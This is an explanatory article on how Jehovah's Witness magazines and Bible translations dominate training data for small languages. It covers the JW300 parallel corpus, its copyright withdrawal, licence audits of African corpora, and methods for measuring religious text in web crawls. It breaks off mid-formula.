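# Jehovah's Witness and Missionary Texts in the Training Data of Small Languages

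## Why religious publishers supply so much of the text in small languages

A low-resource language is one with little digital text or annotated data (text in which people have marked, say, the parts of speech), even if millions of people speak it. In many of these languages, much of the available text comes from Bible translators and the Jehovah's Witnesses, a Christian denomination that publishes its magazines in several hundred languages.

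Two kinds of software depend on such text. Engineers train a machine translation system on a parallel corpus, a collection of sentences paired with their translations. The system translates each sentence, and a program compares the result with the human translation and adjusts the system's internal settings slightly to bring its wording closer. A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, needs only running text. It trains by predicting the next word, and in doing so picks up vocabulary, grammar and whatever the text asserts. English has enormous amounts of news, fiction, manuals and casual conversation for training both kinds of system. Where a New Testament is the longest text in a language, most of the sentences available for training are about the first-century Mediterranean.

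Religious text reaches training data in two main forms, Bible text and Watchtower text. Bible text is any translation of all or part of the Bible, including the New World Translation, which the Jehovah's Witnesses produce. Watchtower text is the other prose the Witnesses publish, mainly in the magazines *The Watchtower* and *Awake!*.

### Missions and translation into local languages

A few thousand readers are seldom a large enough market for a commercial publisher. Religion News Service, in an article favourable to the Witnesses' website, says that commercial sites usually translate only into languages that promise a significant profit. Missions have another reason to translate. In Mbah's *Wycliffe celebrates ‘remarkable moment’ as Bible translation advances at rapid pace*, James Poole, the director of the mission organisation Wycliffe Bible Translators, says that the numbers are not the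 goal and that what matters is people coming to know Jesus through the Bible. One of the Bibles in that article, in the Marakwet language of Kenya, goes back to Edwyn Kiptinness, who in 1962 struggled to follow Scripture in Nandi and hoped that his people would one day read it in the language they understood best. Few commercial projects could have waited as long as this one did for the New Testament, which appeared in 2012, and the whole Bible, which followed in August 2026.

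Protestant churches have favoured local languages since the Reformation. *Modeling the Sacred* (Hutchinson, 2024), a study of how computational linguists use scripture, cites the Anglican Articles of Religion, which call for "such a Tongue as the people understandeth". Other religions privilege one language for their sacred texts, which may partly explain why so much of the religious text in small languages is Christian. Hutchinson also links the worldwide reach of Christian texts to European colonialism.

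According to Wycliffe's figures for September 2026, as Mbah reports them, the complete Bible is available in 807 languages, the New Testament in another 1,844 and shorter portions in 1,519 more. At least some of the Bible is therefore available in 4,170 of the world's roughly 7,400 languages, or about 56%. Translators took 1,900 years to complete the Bible in the first 400 languages and 28 years for the next 400, according to Evangelicals Now's *Technology boosts Bible translations to 800 mark* (2026).

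Some of these languages have very few users. United Bible Societies' *Translation Statistics Report 2025* (2026) lists a first complete Bible for Tokelauan, which has 3,570 users, and first portions of Psalms and Proverbs for Pinuyumaayn in Taiwan, which has 1,570. Size alone does not determine the order of translation, since the same report shows that East Oromo in Ethiopia, with 10.8 million users, received its first complete Bible only in 2025. Much of this text is already digital. The Digital Bible Library, a shared electronic collection, held 4,130 texts in 2,444 languages on 1 January 2026.

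Coverage is still uneven because missions translate to reach readers, and a language with a handful of elderly speakers has few. Wycliffe counts 543 languages in which translation is needed but has not begun, and this figure excludes languages that it judges to have too little vitality to support the work. Engineers will therefore often find no religious text in the most endangered languages.

Missionaries also became linguists, because translating into a language requires working out its sounds and grammar, and often devising a spelling for it. SIL International, a Bible translation organisation in the United States, went on to provide tools for other linguists too. For example, it administers the three-letter codes of the international standard ISO 639-3, which many datasets use to label their languages. In September 2009 the journal *Language* printed five articles on SIL's relationship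 with linguistics. According to Hutchinson's summary, Lise Dobrin and Jeff Good described how academic linguists had at times come to rely on SIL's technical infrastructure, partly because universities gave them little credit for building and maintaining their own. They also pointed out that the most endangered languages are the least likely to get SIL's attention.

The contributors to that issue disagreed with SIL about what a language is for. Courtney Handman observed that SIL separates a people's linguistic identity from its religious identity, whereas UNESCO holds that sustaining a language means sustaining the worldview and practices that go with it. Patience Epps and Herb Ladley argued that successful evangelism displaces or transforms traditional beliefs. Hutchinson sees the linguists' "partnership of convenience" as an early version of the reliance on Bible translations that later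 developed in parts of language technology. The comparison seems fair, because in both cases secular researchers needed something that was expensive and unrewarding to make, and a religious body had already made it for its own reasons.

### The Jehovah's Witnesses as publishers

The Jehovah's Witnesses grew out of a Bible study group that Charles Taze Russell and others formed in Pittsburgh in 1870, and they took their present name in 1931. They treat the Bible as their authority, reject the Trinity and believe that God's kingdom will soon replace all human governments. Outsiders know them mostly for preaching from door to door and refusing military service and blood transfusions. Jehovah's Witnesses' *Fast Facts* gives the year's peak number of Witnesses as 9,205,326, in 241 lands, and their *2025 Grand Totals* gives a monthly average of 9,047,083 people taking part in preaching.

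*The Watchtower* has appeared since July 1879 and now comes in two editions. The public edition, which Witnesses hand out to anyone interested, has one new issue a year, in 461 languages. The study edition comes out monthly for use at congregation meetings, in 541 languages. The New World Translation exists in whole or in part in 352. Jehovah’s Witnesses' *Good News in 500 Languages* charts the growth up to 2010, and more recent counts extend it:

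| Year | Languages of the New World Translation | Languages of other Witness publications |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 1 | 88 |
| 1970 | 7 | 165 |
| 1990 | 13 | 200 |
| 2010 | 80 | 500 |
| 2026 | 352 | more than 1,100 (any content on jw.org) |

The last figure, from a statement reported by Peoples Gazette (2026), is a looser measure than those in the rows above because it covers any material on the Witnesses' website, jw.org. More than 100 of the site's languages are sign languages, for which the content is video, according to Zodiak Malawi's *Providing People With Comfort and Hope in the “Language of One’s Heart”*. Even so, few secular sites come close. Global by Design's *Will Google retake the lead as the world’s most multilingual website?* (2024) gives just over 1,000 languages for jw.org and roughly 240 for Google Translate.

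Wycliffe's Bible totals may leave out some of the Witnesses' translations. Mbah's article names American Sign Language as the only sign language with a complete Bible, but the Witnesses' New World Translation is available in full in nine. Anyone estimating how much Bible text a language has could therefore miss this translation unless they look for it separately.

Jehovah's Witnesses say they translate into languages with only a few thousand speakers because, according to 1 Timothy, God wants all sorts of people to be saved. One of their older articles describes tracts and brochures in Nauruan (some 7,000 speakers), Tokelauan (4,500) and Rotuman (12,000), and monthly editions of *The Watchtower* in Niuean and Tuvaluan. They also publish in languages that few Witnesses use. In February 2026, the group released Matthew and Philippians in Paraguayan Sign Language, which has an estimated 35,000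 users, just over 140 of them Witnesses (Jehovah's Witnesses, 2026).

The way the translators work affects the text an engineer later gets. According to the publisher's own article in Awake!, *Breaking the Language Barrier* (2016), a department in New York writes and checks every text in English, then sends it to hundreds of translation teams, most of whom live where people speak the language. A team first reads and discusses the whole article. One translator then types a paragraph while the others follow on their screens and check that no idea has been left out or added. Someone reads the paragraph aloud, and if the reader stumbles, the team asks why. The teams keep a dictionary of common terms and phrases and can search all their earlier translations. Some weeks later, the New York department sends final adjustments to the English, and the team goes over its translation again.

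This procedure is nearly ideal for building a parallel corpus because it produces careful translations of the same English article in hundreds of languages, with consistent terminology. But every sentence in the small language was translated from English, on a subject that an editor in New York chose. A Tuvaluan magazine of this kind may be written in good Tuvaluan, but it contains very little that a Tuvaluan decided to write about. Because each team reuses its stored terms, a single word choice can also recur across decades of issues.

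### Magazine prose and scripture

Watchtower text and Bible text differ in domain (subject matter and style). The Witnesses publish both, so the two can be compared within a single publisher. The New World Translation, whose makers set out to avoid archaic language, still opens with "darkness upon the surface of the watery deep". A study article in a simplified edition of The Watchtower includes the sentence "Humans use many different languages, but this is not a problem for Jehovah." The Watchtower sentence is short, modern and plain. It also states a religious belief as fact without attributing it to anyone, as magazines written for believers usually do. Study articles consist of numbered paragraphs, each with a printed question that the congregation answers at its weekly meeting.

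*Awake!* covers more subjects outside doctrine. In reader reports from its 2016 article, a woman in Madagascar credits the Malagasy edition with helping her control her temper and mentions its advice on eating and exercise. An endocrinologist in India uses Gujarati articles to teach about health. After she spoke at a school on drug and alcohol abuse, students told her that their fathers now spent less money on drink and more on their children. These letters were printed to promote the magazine, so they are poor evidence of its effects, but they do show what it covers. Zodiak Malawi lists family life, mental health and happiness among the topics on jw.org. Such prose adds words for doctors, wages and quarrels between husband and wife to a system's training data, in articles that draw their advice from the Bible.

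Bible text offers less of this. It has names like Nebuchadnezzar and stories about kings, flocks, sacrifices and journeys on foot. Hutchinson reports an observation by the linguists Nicholas Evans and Hans-Jürgen Sasse that parallel Bibles will show how to translate "arise!" and "Cain fought with Abel" but will not help with the concepts particular to a culture. Translations differ more in how archaic their language is than in their subject matter. United Bible Societies keeps revising older translations so that present-day speakers can follow them, and a Bible from 2025 may read quite naturally where one from 1900 does not, but these revisions don't add modern subjects.

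### What attracts engineers

Engineers use Bible text anyway, for practical reasons that Hutchinson takes from a 1999 paper by Philip Resnik and colleagues: the Bible exists in over 2,000 languages, often in several versions each, translators take great care over it, electronic copies are easy to get and free to use, and it has a standard structure.

Verse numbering saves the most work. With two versions of an ordinary document, an engineer has to find out which sentences correspond, and alignment software makes mistakes wherever a translator has split or merged sentences. Genesis 1:3 has the same number in Marakwet and in Korean, so a short script can pair the two verses even if the engineer knows neither language. The script pairs whole verses, which can hold more than one sentence, as Genesis 1:3 does in the New World Translation. But a full Bible yields about 31,000 pairs and a New Testament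 just under 8,000, and since translations share the numbering (with small differences between traditions), any language can be paired with any other. The 807 languages with a complete Bible make some 325,000 possible combinations, and for most of them it is hard to imagine anyone commissioning a direct translation.

Magazine articles have no verse numbers, but they are attractive because they are written in modern prose, translated from a common English source and free to read on one website. Free access does not mean permission to copy, though. Resnik's remark about free use applies better to old translations than to new ones, and the Witnesses' online library carries a copyright notice. Copyright later determined what happened to JW300, a parallel corpus of 343 languages taken from jw.org.

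To estimate how common the use of scripture has become in computational linguistics, Hutchinson searched the ACL Anthology, the field's main online archive of papers, on 10 August 2023. He ran each search ten times because the archive's search engine returns unstable totals. "Bible" returned between 1,920 and 3,890 results, "quran" between 291 and 547, and the alternative spelling "koran" between 131 and 248. "Vedas" returned 22 to 51, "tripitaka" 7, and "daozang", the Taoist canon, none. These totals include papers that mention a word only once in passing, so they set only a loose upper limit on how many papers use the texts.

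He then took the first 100 results for "bible", removed 12 that were duplicates, not in English or not research papers, and coded the remaining 88 by hand. Twenty, or 23%, were about machine translation, the largest group. Another 16 introduced a new corpus or other resource, and five were about language modelling or pretraining. Only three were about translating the Bible itself, and four studied it as literature. Of the 88 papers, 48% concerned at least one Indigenous language. Of 64 papers that mentioned "koran", 73% were about machine translation, typically with Quran verses in the test data.

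These percentages are uncertain because the search engine ranked the 100 papers by relevance, so they are not a random sample, and because Hutchinson alone decided which languages counted as Indigenous. He suggests that asking the communities would have been better. Another coder could easily have arrived at a figure several points away from 48%, but it would take a much larger difference to remove the link between Bible text and small languages.

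Researchers say openly that they use the Bible because it is available in so many languages. When Hutchinson collected sentences from papers containing the words "the Bible is", he found descriptions such as "readily available", "massively multilingual" and "often the only resource available for many languages", but few mentions that the book is a religious one. More than 60% of the dated papers in his combined Bible and Koran sample came out between 2019 and 2023. However, the field's main conference accepted about twelve times as many papers in 2023 as in 2004, so he treats this as weak evidence that researchers use scripture more often than they used to. Papers also cover more languages than before. Ten papers in the sample, all published since 2014, handle more than 500 languages each.

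## How JW300 was built, used and withdrawn

JW300 gave engineers a ready-made parallel corpus of the Witnesses' magazines in 343 languages. Agić and Vulić (2019) presented it in *JW300* at a conference in Florence that July. They wanted to end what they called the proxy fallacy, the habit of testing methods meant for small languages on large ones because only large ones have test data.

### Collecting and aligning the text

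Agić and Vulić downloaded all the publications on jw.org, the vast majority of them articles from *Awake!* and *The Watchtower*. Each article has an identifier that stays the same in every translation, so a program can match the Zulu and Croatian versions of an article, much as it can use verse numbers to match two Bibles. The identifiers only match whole articles, so matching the sentences took more work.

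They first converted the web pages to plain text, then used Polyglot, a multilingual software package, to put each sentence on its own line and split the text into tokens (words and punctuation marks). Polyglot had no rules for many of the languages, so for roughly 40% of all articles they ran its language identifier on the text and applied the rules of the supported language it identified as the closest fit. Finally, they used a program called Yasa, with its default settings, to align the sentences of each pair of articles for every pair of languages.

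Both sentence splitting and alignment produce errors, even between large languages. A copy of the English–Arabic part of JW300 on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, includes a January 2000 article on blood transfusion. The splitting software treated the full stop in "Dr." as the end of a sentence and left "But early in the 20th century, Dr." on its own line. The alignment in the same passage slips by one sentence, so a system trained on it is given an Arabic sentence about wounded soldiers as the translation of an English one about how quickly blood clots.

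How often this happens depends on the language. *Pre-Trained Multilingual Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2022) cites two earlier studies that verified the corpus's quality for African languages. But native speakers judged the alignment to be poor for the languages in the 2022 study that use non-Latin scripts. It therefore makes sense for anyone who still has a copy to ask a speaker of the language to read a few hundred pairs before relying on it.

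### Size and coverage

The finished corpus held 1,335,376 articles, with a little over 109 million sentences and 1.48 billion tokens. It covered 54,376 language pairs. Multiplying the number of language pairs by their average size gives about 5 billion sentence pairs, but these count the same 109 million sentences repeatedly across different language pairs.

JW300 has an average of 92,112 aligned sentences per language pair, which Agić and Vulić round to about 100,000. Some later descriptions, including Hutchinson's, change this to 100,000 sentences per language. The average is a poor guide to any particular pair because the standard deviation is almost twice as large. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) reports 459,871 sentence pairs for English and Yorùbá, about fifteen times the 30,760 verse pairs obtained from the Bible in the same work. Smaller languages typically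 have between 50,000 and 100,000 sentences.

OPUS is the largest public store of parallel corpora. According to OPUS's *The Open Parallel Corpus*, a national computing centre in Finland hosts it, and its front page now lists about 103 billion sentence pairs in 1,038 languages. In 2019 OPUS already had over 100 million sentence pairs for English and German, while JW300 had 2.1 million. But JW300 had more for Afrikaans and Croatian, with 990,000 pairs to OPUS's 300,000. All of the OPUS text for that pair was translated menus and messages from Linux software, so JW300 was the only one of the two sources with ordinary paragraphs in these languages, which few people translate between directly.

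Agić and Vulić tested the corpus on two tasks. In one, they placed the words of two languages in a shared numerical space, so that each word would lie close to its translation. A method that used no bilingual data almost always failed for Maltese and Marathi. A simple method given 5,000 word pairs from JW300 raised the English–Maltese score from 0.001 to 0.131, on a scale where 1 means the right translation always comes first. The test words also came from JW300, which favours the corpus. On a word list from outside JW300, the gain was about 0.03 for both English–Estonian and English–Croatian. They did not run this check for Maltese or Marathi, where the corpus had made the most difference.

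The other task was part-of-speech tagging. The program tagged sentences in well-supported languages and used the alignments to copy the labels to a language treated as if it had no tagged text. Taggers trained this way averaged 80.8% accuracy across 17 languages, compared with 73.4% for an earlier system that used the Bible. The method may explain part of that gap, since the newer system filtered out noisy sentences and used a more recent tagger. A much more elaborate system reached 81.4%.

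### Magazine prose and the "-ish" licence

Most of the text in JW300 is magazine prose. The issue of *Awake!* in the English–Arabic copy, for example, has articles on coffee and cholesterol, learning a foreign language, mothers with AIDS and the world of insects. It also has a long feature on surgery without blood, which opens with a Belgian who refused a transfusion for religious reasons and survived a liver transplant. Several accounts nonetheless describe JW300 as a Bible corpus. CIPIT, a Kenyan centre for intellectual property law, says in *“AI for Good” Case 1* that it consists primarily of biblical translations. Cashdan (2025), in *Pan-African Masakhane Initiative hindered by gatekeeping*, writes of aligned Bible texts, and *MMTAfrica* (2022), a translation model for African languages, assigns the sentences to the "biblical domain".

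Anyone who uses JW300 expecting scripture would prepare for the wrong problems. Removing Bible verses, for example, would still leave the Witnesses' teaching on blood, customs and family life. The user could also misjudge copyright, which has expired on some old Bibles but not on a magazine from 2000.

JW300's languages are also often misdescribed. The case study *Masakhane*, which CIPIT's summary links to, says JW300 covers over 300 African languages. *The Low-Resource Double Bind* (2021) counts 101, fewer than a third of the languages in the corpus.

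Agić and Vulić raised the problem of religious content themselves. They called bias the crucial caveat and asked whether people could indiscriminately train complex systems on JW300 and so spread jw.org's attitude towards gender differences. On their conference poster, they asked more broadly, ["What should we (not) learn from this dataset?"](S18) Their answer depended on the task. For training a part-of-speech tagger, they doubted that psalms or Ubuntu menus were better than *The Watchtower*. They also argued, crediting an anonymous reviewer, that a corpus with a known bias could help people study bias.

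Agić and Vulić were less careful about permission. Their paper calls the corpus freely available for all non-commercial use, refers readers to jw.org for the exact terms, and describes those terms as very close to a Creative Commons licence called CC-BY-NC-SA. Their poster lists the licence as "CC-BY-NC-SA-ish". CC-BY-NC-SA lets people copy and adapt a work for non-commercial purposes if they credit its creator and share the result under the same licence. But a Creative Commons licence applies only if the rights holder grants it, and the Witnesses had written their own terms. Other papers also described the corpus as free for non-commercial use, including *Contextual Text Embeddings for Twi* (2021), which used JW300 to train models for a language of Ghana.

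### Masakhane's baseline models

Masakhane is a network of researchers who build language technology for African languages. It had more than 2,000 members by 2024, according to *How African NLP Experts Are Navigating the Challenges of Copyright* (Okorie and Marivate, 2024). Marivate is one of the network's founders. Its members had little money to commission translations, and for many of their languages JW300 was one of the few large sources of aligned text.

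Volunteers used JW300 to train baselines, simple first systems that later researchers try to beat. A volunteer ran a script that downloaded two languages from the corpus, such as English and Zulu, and split their words into shorter pieces that recur often, a technique called byte-pair encoding. This helps in a language such as Zulu, where a single word can carry the meaning of an English phrase and many whole words occur only once or twice. The volunteer then trained a translation model on the result. Because the corpus had the same format in every language, someone else could run the same script for Yorùbá.

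Masakhane's researchers also took test sentences from JW300. *The Low-Resource Double Bind* describes how they chose the sentences that occurred most often in the corpus across African languages and removed them from the training data. This gave the test sets similar content, which made scores more comparable between languages. But a model could score well by translating phrases that Witness magazines repeat, so a high score was weak evidence of how it would handle a news report.

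Other researchers soon relied on the corpus. *The Low-Resource Double Bind* used it to study how far one can shrink a translation model, and *MMTAfrica* lists it as its first source of parallel text. By March 2024, Hutchinson had counted over 180 citations.

### Removal, audit and refusal

Accounts of the withdrawal often merge three events. OPUS stopped distributing JW300, lawyers at CIPIT examined Masakhane's use of it, and the Witnesses refused Masakhane permission. The dates suggest the events happened in that order.

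People could apparently still get JW300's files in late March 2021. On 26 March, AkashPB (2021), in *JW300 usage allowed ?*, asked the organisers of a Yorùbá translation contest whether participants could still use the corpus, because a related contest had barred it. Someone later asked in the same thread how to open the files. The question about permission is only weak evidence of copyright trouble, because the other contest may have excluded the corpus for unrelated reasons.

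JW300 was no longer available by the following summer. Palen-Michel, Kim and Lignos (2022) wrote that this was because it had been distributed without the copyright holders' permission. Their explanation appears in a version of *Multilingual Open Text Release 1*, a paper about their public-domain news corpus, dated 9 June 2022. They added that they had begun their own project before JW300 became unavailable.

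OPUS does not appear to have published an explanation. In its standard notice, it promises to remove files immediately if any doubt arises about their legality, so a single complaint could have been enough. Okorie and Marivate attribute the removal to a decision by the copyright holder, which would be consistent with that policy, but they don't date the decision. They write that the holder took the corpus out of the "public domain", but JW300 was never in the public domain in the legal sense, which covers only works that nobody owns.

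CIPIT carried out its audit in 2023. According to the case study *Masakhane*, the centre found that the copyright notice on the Witnesses' website explicitly prohibited text and data mining, the automated copying and analysis of text. Masakhane then asked for permission and the Witnesses declined. Hutchinson gives the same year and order of events. Okorie and Marivate cite an article of 16 May 2023 on the website Walled Culture whose title refers to a "Blatant No" from a copyright holder. If these accounts are right, the audit and the refusal both took place between January and mid-May 2023.

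*Open but Incompatible* (van Gassen, 2026), a study of the licences of African language corpora, gives a different order of events, in which OPUS removed JW300 after a legal audit had confirmed a violation of the website's terms. If this was CIPIT's audit, this conflicts with the June 2022 paper. Most likely, OPUS removed the corpus by mid-2022 and Masakhane went on using copies its members already had until CIPIT advised against it. OPUS could also have restored the corpus and removed it again, or there could have been an earlier audit, but no account mentions either.

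The Witnesses do not seem to have explained their refusal in public, but they do enforce their copyright in other settings. According to Truth & Transparency's *truth transparency settles with watch tower* (2020), the Witnesses' governing organisation, Watch Tower, sued that website for copyright infringement in April 2020. The site could not raise enough money for its defence and settled by taking down documents. In a separate dispute, Watch Tower sent Google subpoenas to identify an anonymous person it accused of infringement, according to the digital rights group EFF, which represented the other side. Neither dispute involved language researchers, so the two cases are limited evidence of how the Witnesses would respond to a university that trained a model on their texts.

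The consequences for Masakhane were immediate. The case study *Masakhane* reports that the network had to halt translation projects and could not deploy or share models trained on JW300. It adds that the network turned to community data collection, such as Kencorpus. But Okorie and Marivate date Kencorpus, a project of three Kenyan universities, to early 2021, before the audit.

### Legal questions for a builder

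Anyone who finds a corpus like JW300 should first check the terms of the website its text came from, though researchers have read jw.org's terms in very different ways. Agić and Vulić saw something close to a Creative Commons licence, while CIPIT found an outright ban on mining. *JWSign* (2023), a collection of Bible translations in sign languages, rests on a narrower reading than Agić and Vulić's, in which people may share links and download media for "personal and noncommercial purposes". It therefore provides links and a program that loads the videos from jw.org, rather than copies. Its makers also asked the Witnesses' legal offices in New York and in Thun, Switzerland, for explicit permission.

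The wording of the site's terms may have changed between 2019 and 2023, or Agić and Vulić may have read the terms as more permissive than they were. Neither their paper nor the case study quotes the terms that applied at the time of the crawl. A dated copy, which takes a minute to save, would have settled the question.

A builder who gets the text from someone else also needs to know whether that person had the right to license it. Okorie and Marivate quote an Igbo saying to the effect that people always recommend sharing property when it belongs to someone else. Agić and Vulić could license their own work, such as the alignments, but they did not own the articles. *ICJ-Graph* (2026), a collection of documents from the International Court of Justice, is licensed more carefully. Its licence covers only the parts its makers created, not the court's documents, even though anyone can read those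 online. Builders therefore need to check a licence label on OPUS or Hugging Face against the original source.

The obvious remedy is to ask the owner for permission. *AI4D -- African Language Program* (2021) points out that this can be difficult in Africa, because most authors and organisations that publish in African languages have little or no online presence. The Witnesses are easier to reach, but they refused permission.

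Anyone who builds a corpus without permission has to rely on an exception in copyright law. The European Union has two for text and data mining, both in a 2019 directive. One lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions mine works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them. The other lets anyone mine for any purpose, including a commercial one, unless the rights holder has opted out. The case study *Masakhane* says that, according to recent German case law, a reservation in a website's terms is enough to opt out of commercial mining. This has been contentious, because the directive gives machine-readable means as its example of how to reserve rights online, and terms of use are written for people. A university would probably qualify for the research exception, but it is less clear whether an informal network of volunteers would.

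Neither exception clearly allows a researcher to put the corpus online for others. *RefinedGAW* (2026), a dataset of German academic web pages, describes the conditions for keeping and redistributing a corpus as much less settled than those for mining it. Its makers publish a list of web addresses with information about each document, and a tool that downloads whatever is still public and checks it against the original. JW300, by contrast, offered the full text for download. Even if Agić and Vulić could have defended the mining under today's European rules, OPUS would have needed a separate justification for distributing the result.

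US courts decide fair use case by case. According to the case study, they increasingly accept training AI models as fair use, especially when the use is transformative and does not harm the market for the original. The Witnesses give their magazines away, so a court might see little market to harm. But posting the articles is harder to call transformative than training a model on them, and a ruling about training would not automatically protect a site that hosts the text.

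According to the same case study, most African countries have neither a clear exception for text and data mining nor a fair use doctrine. Some have older copyright exceptions for research or private study, but as of 2026 it would be unwise for a builder to assume, without local advice, that these cover copying a whole website. The case study argues for adding data mining exceptions to African copyright laws and notes that support for the idea is growing.

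A contract may override a copyright exception. The case study treats the ban in jw.org's terms as overriding any exception or fair use defence, which is too broad, as its own discussion shows. EU law does not let a contract override the research exception. Contracts also generally bind only the people who agree to them, and it is hard to see how someone who downloaded JW300 from OPUS, and may never have visited jw.org, accepted its terms. That person would still have needed a licence or an exception, because copyright applied to the download regardless of any contract.

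Finally, each step of a project may fall under a different country's law. If a volunteer in Kenya downloads the text, a colleague at a German university trains a model on it and a company in the United States hosts the result, the German colleague may be the only one who can use the EU's research exception. According to the case study, legal risk varied among Masakhane's members for this reason. When members share all their data and models, the simplest safe course is to follow the strictest of the laws involved, so a contributor gains little from generous exceptions at home.

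### The 2026 licence audit

van Gassen checked the licences of more than twenty families of corpora used for African languages and worked out which of them people can lawfully combine. He applied the result to three languages: Kituba, Zarma and Moore. JW300 is his example of outright prohibition, but he found problems with datasets whose makers had tried to license them openly.

A builder who merges a CC-BY-SA dataset with a CC-BY-NC one cannot publish the result without breaking one of the licences, even though both datasets are free to download. CC-BY-SA requires anyone who publishes an adaptation to use the same licence, which permits commercial use, while CC-BY-NC forbids it.

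Licence labels can also be wrong. WAXAL, a collection of African speech data, has a stated licence of CC-BY 4.0, which its Hugging Face page contradicts. Tanzil, a collection of Quran translations, is labelled CC-BY, which omits a NoDerivs clause restricting altered versions. The audit's two abstracts differ on what such a clause forbids. According to the abstract posted online in June 2026, it prohibits tokenisation and annotation, but according to the one in the *Proceedings of Resources for African Indigenous Languages (RAIL) 2026 @ LREC 2026* (2026), it prohibits only redistributing the tokenised or annotated text. The second version is closer to the current Creative Commons NoDerivs licences, which let people make adaptations but not share them.

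The audit also shows that 402 of the 405 source addresses for the Congolese Radio Corpus no longer work. Someone who publishes links instead of text to avoid a copyright problem could find after a few years that almost nothing is left to download.

In the published abstract, van Gassen calls lawful use an ethical baseline, because African language communities have little recourse when others violate a licence, and violations add to existing inequalities of power. This argument is persuasive where a community owns the text, but it fits JW300 less well, because a well-resourced American publisher holds the rights and speakers of the languages were among those who lost the resource.

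Unclear permissions are common in the field. *Copyright Compliance and Licensing Patterns in African NLP Datasets* (Kolobe and Monyebodi, 2026) scored 249 African projects on copyright status, licence clarity, legal basis for using the data and whether anyone had analysed the intellectual property. It rated 60 projects as high risk, 144 as medium and 45 as low. Because the score depends partly on documentation, a project could rate badly without having infringed anything.

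### Copies and trained models

OPUS stopped offering JW300 but could not recall the copies people had already downloaded. Anyone can still read one of them, the English–Arabic text, on Hugging Face. At least one separate collection also came from jw.org. Kielipankki's *Jehovah’s Witnesses Magazines 2010-2016* describes a corpus that the Language Bank of Finland harvested from the site in all available languages, and lists versions for its search tool as coming soon.

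Nobody seems to have counted the models trained on JW300. The Twi models and *MMTAfrica* are documented cases, and the 180 or more papers that cite the corpus probably describe many others. The translation models that the OPUS group trains on its own collection may include more. If a model's documentation names OPUS as a source and predates the middle of 2022, an auditor should ask for the list of corpora used to train it. Masakhane held back its own models after the audit, but whether training on unlicensed text makes a model infringe copyright is a separate legal question, and the answer may differ between countries.

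Witness text can enter a model's training data even if its developers avoid JW300, because the magazines remain on a public website and web crawlers collect them directly. Hutchinson reports that this happened with one large multilingual dataset.

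## Measuring how much of a language's text is religious

The withdrawal of JW300 had no effect on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that builders of language models often start with. They sort the pages using language identification software, which guesses the language of each page. In a language with few websites, one large religious site can supply most of the pages. Several teams have tried to count how often this happens, and different methods have produced rather different results.

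### Counts from web crawls

Hutchinson noted Witness text in the large dataset that Google researchers built from every Common Crawl snapshot available in August 2022. Kudugunta, Caswell and colleagues (2023) describe in *MADLAD-400* how they checked it. Kudugunta and Caswell divided 498 languages evenly between them, partly according to which scripts each could read, and looked at 20 documents in each language. They did not speak most of the languages, so when they could not tell what they were looking at, they searched the web for a few of the sentences and took clues from the website. They could also leave a short note for later users, such as that a language's text was "100% Bible".

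They recorded significant amounts of Bible text in 141 of the 498 languages (28%), Witness text in 37 (7%) and text from the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints in two. Hutchinson repeats this tally and adds that they reported no significant amounts of Quran text. A language can appear in more than one count, so the counts can't be added together.

The tally does not define "significant", which could mean a quarter of the documents or all of them. The notes were optional, so a language without one may still have had religious text. Twenty documents is also a small sample. If a tenth of a language's documents came from the Witnesses, about 12% of such samples would contain none. A person who can't read a language may still recognise a Bible page from its verse numbers and names, but an *Awake!* article on family budgets has neither. The count of 37 is therefore probably further below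 its true number than the count of 141 is. The tally also describes a preliminary dataset. Kudugunta and colleagues dropped 79 languages and tightened their filters before releasing the rest.

*Glot500* (Imani, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports a "higher proportion of religious data" in its training text than in that of an older model, XLM-R, but gives no figure. Imani and colleagues gathered text in 511 languages from about 150 sources, including religious ones, and used it to continue training XLM-R, which covers about 100 languages. They then tested whether the new model could match English sentences to their translations. In languages XLM-R had not covered, accuracy rose from 7.4% to 43.2% on Bible verses and from 32.6% to 59.8% on Tatoeba, a collection of sentences for language learners. They attribute the larger gain on the Bible to the higher proportion of religious text. The scores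 are weak support for this explanation, since the Bible test covered 275 of these languages and the Tatoeba test only 28. In the languages XLM-R already covered, the gain was larger on Tatoeba.

In *FineWeb2*, a more recent study of far more languages, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) sorted text from 96 Common Crawl snapshots into 1,868 combinations of language and script. They listed the websites that supplied the most text across small languages, picked out by hand those devoted to the Bible or run by Wikipedia and its sister projects, and counted the documents from each. These sites supplied more than half of the documents in 1,320 of the combinations (about 71%), mostly because of the Bible sites.

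However, their list of Bible sites includes jw.org and churchofjesuschrist.org, so an article on cholesterol from *Awake!* counts as Bible content. The total is therefore a poor measure of how much Watchtower text there is. It may also understate the overall amount of religious text, because the list has only about forty sites and would not include a local church's website.

The two totals, 28% in 2023 and 71% in 2025, don't show a rise, because FineWeb2 has nearly four times as many entries as the Google audit. Of FineWeb2's entries, 642 have 100 documents or fewer, and a single Bible website can easily supply most of the documents in an entry that small.

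Developers train on this text both by keeping it in web crawls and by adding scripture deliberately. *Apertus* (2025), an open language model, kept all of FineWeb2's languages in their natural proportions and applied quality filters only to the 20 largest. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which describes translation systems for 1,600 languages, uses Bible text as one of its main parallel datasets for both training and testing. An audit therefore has to cover the datasets a team added by hand as well as its web crawl.

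### An audit in five steps

An auditor can get a better figure for one language by running five checks, starting with the one that takes the least work. The checks are meant to sort each document into one of four groups: Bible text, Watchtower text, other religious text and everything else.

The first check uses web addresses. The auditor counts the documents from each website and labels the largest sites by hand, as Penedo and colleagues did, but keeps jw.org separate from the Bible sites. Since jw.org also hosts a Bible, the New World Translation, the auditor then has to separate its Bible pages from its magazine articles. This check is quick, but it can't be used on datasets whose makers didn't keep the addresses.

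The next method is verse matching, in which a program looks for long runs of words, say eight in a row, that also occur in a known Bible translation. *The eBible Corpus* (2023) provides 1,009 translations in 833 languages that can serve as reference text. A document is Bible text if the matching runs cover most of it, but more likely an article that quotes scripture if they cover only a sentence or two. The program can't detect text from a translation that is missing from the reference collection, so an auditor should check whether the collection includes the New World Translation.

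Marker words can identify religious prose that isn't scripture. These are words or spellings that one publisher uses much more than others do. Imani and colleagues came across an example in Acholi, a language of Uganda and South Sudan, where the Witnesses' text has the spelling "dong" and the Bible text spells the same word differently. To find such words systematically, an auditor could adapt a ratio that Penedo and colleagues use to find words typical of one language. For publishers, it would be

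affinity = *w* / (*w* + *o*)

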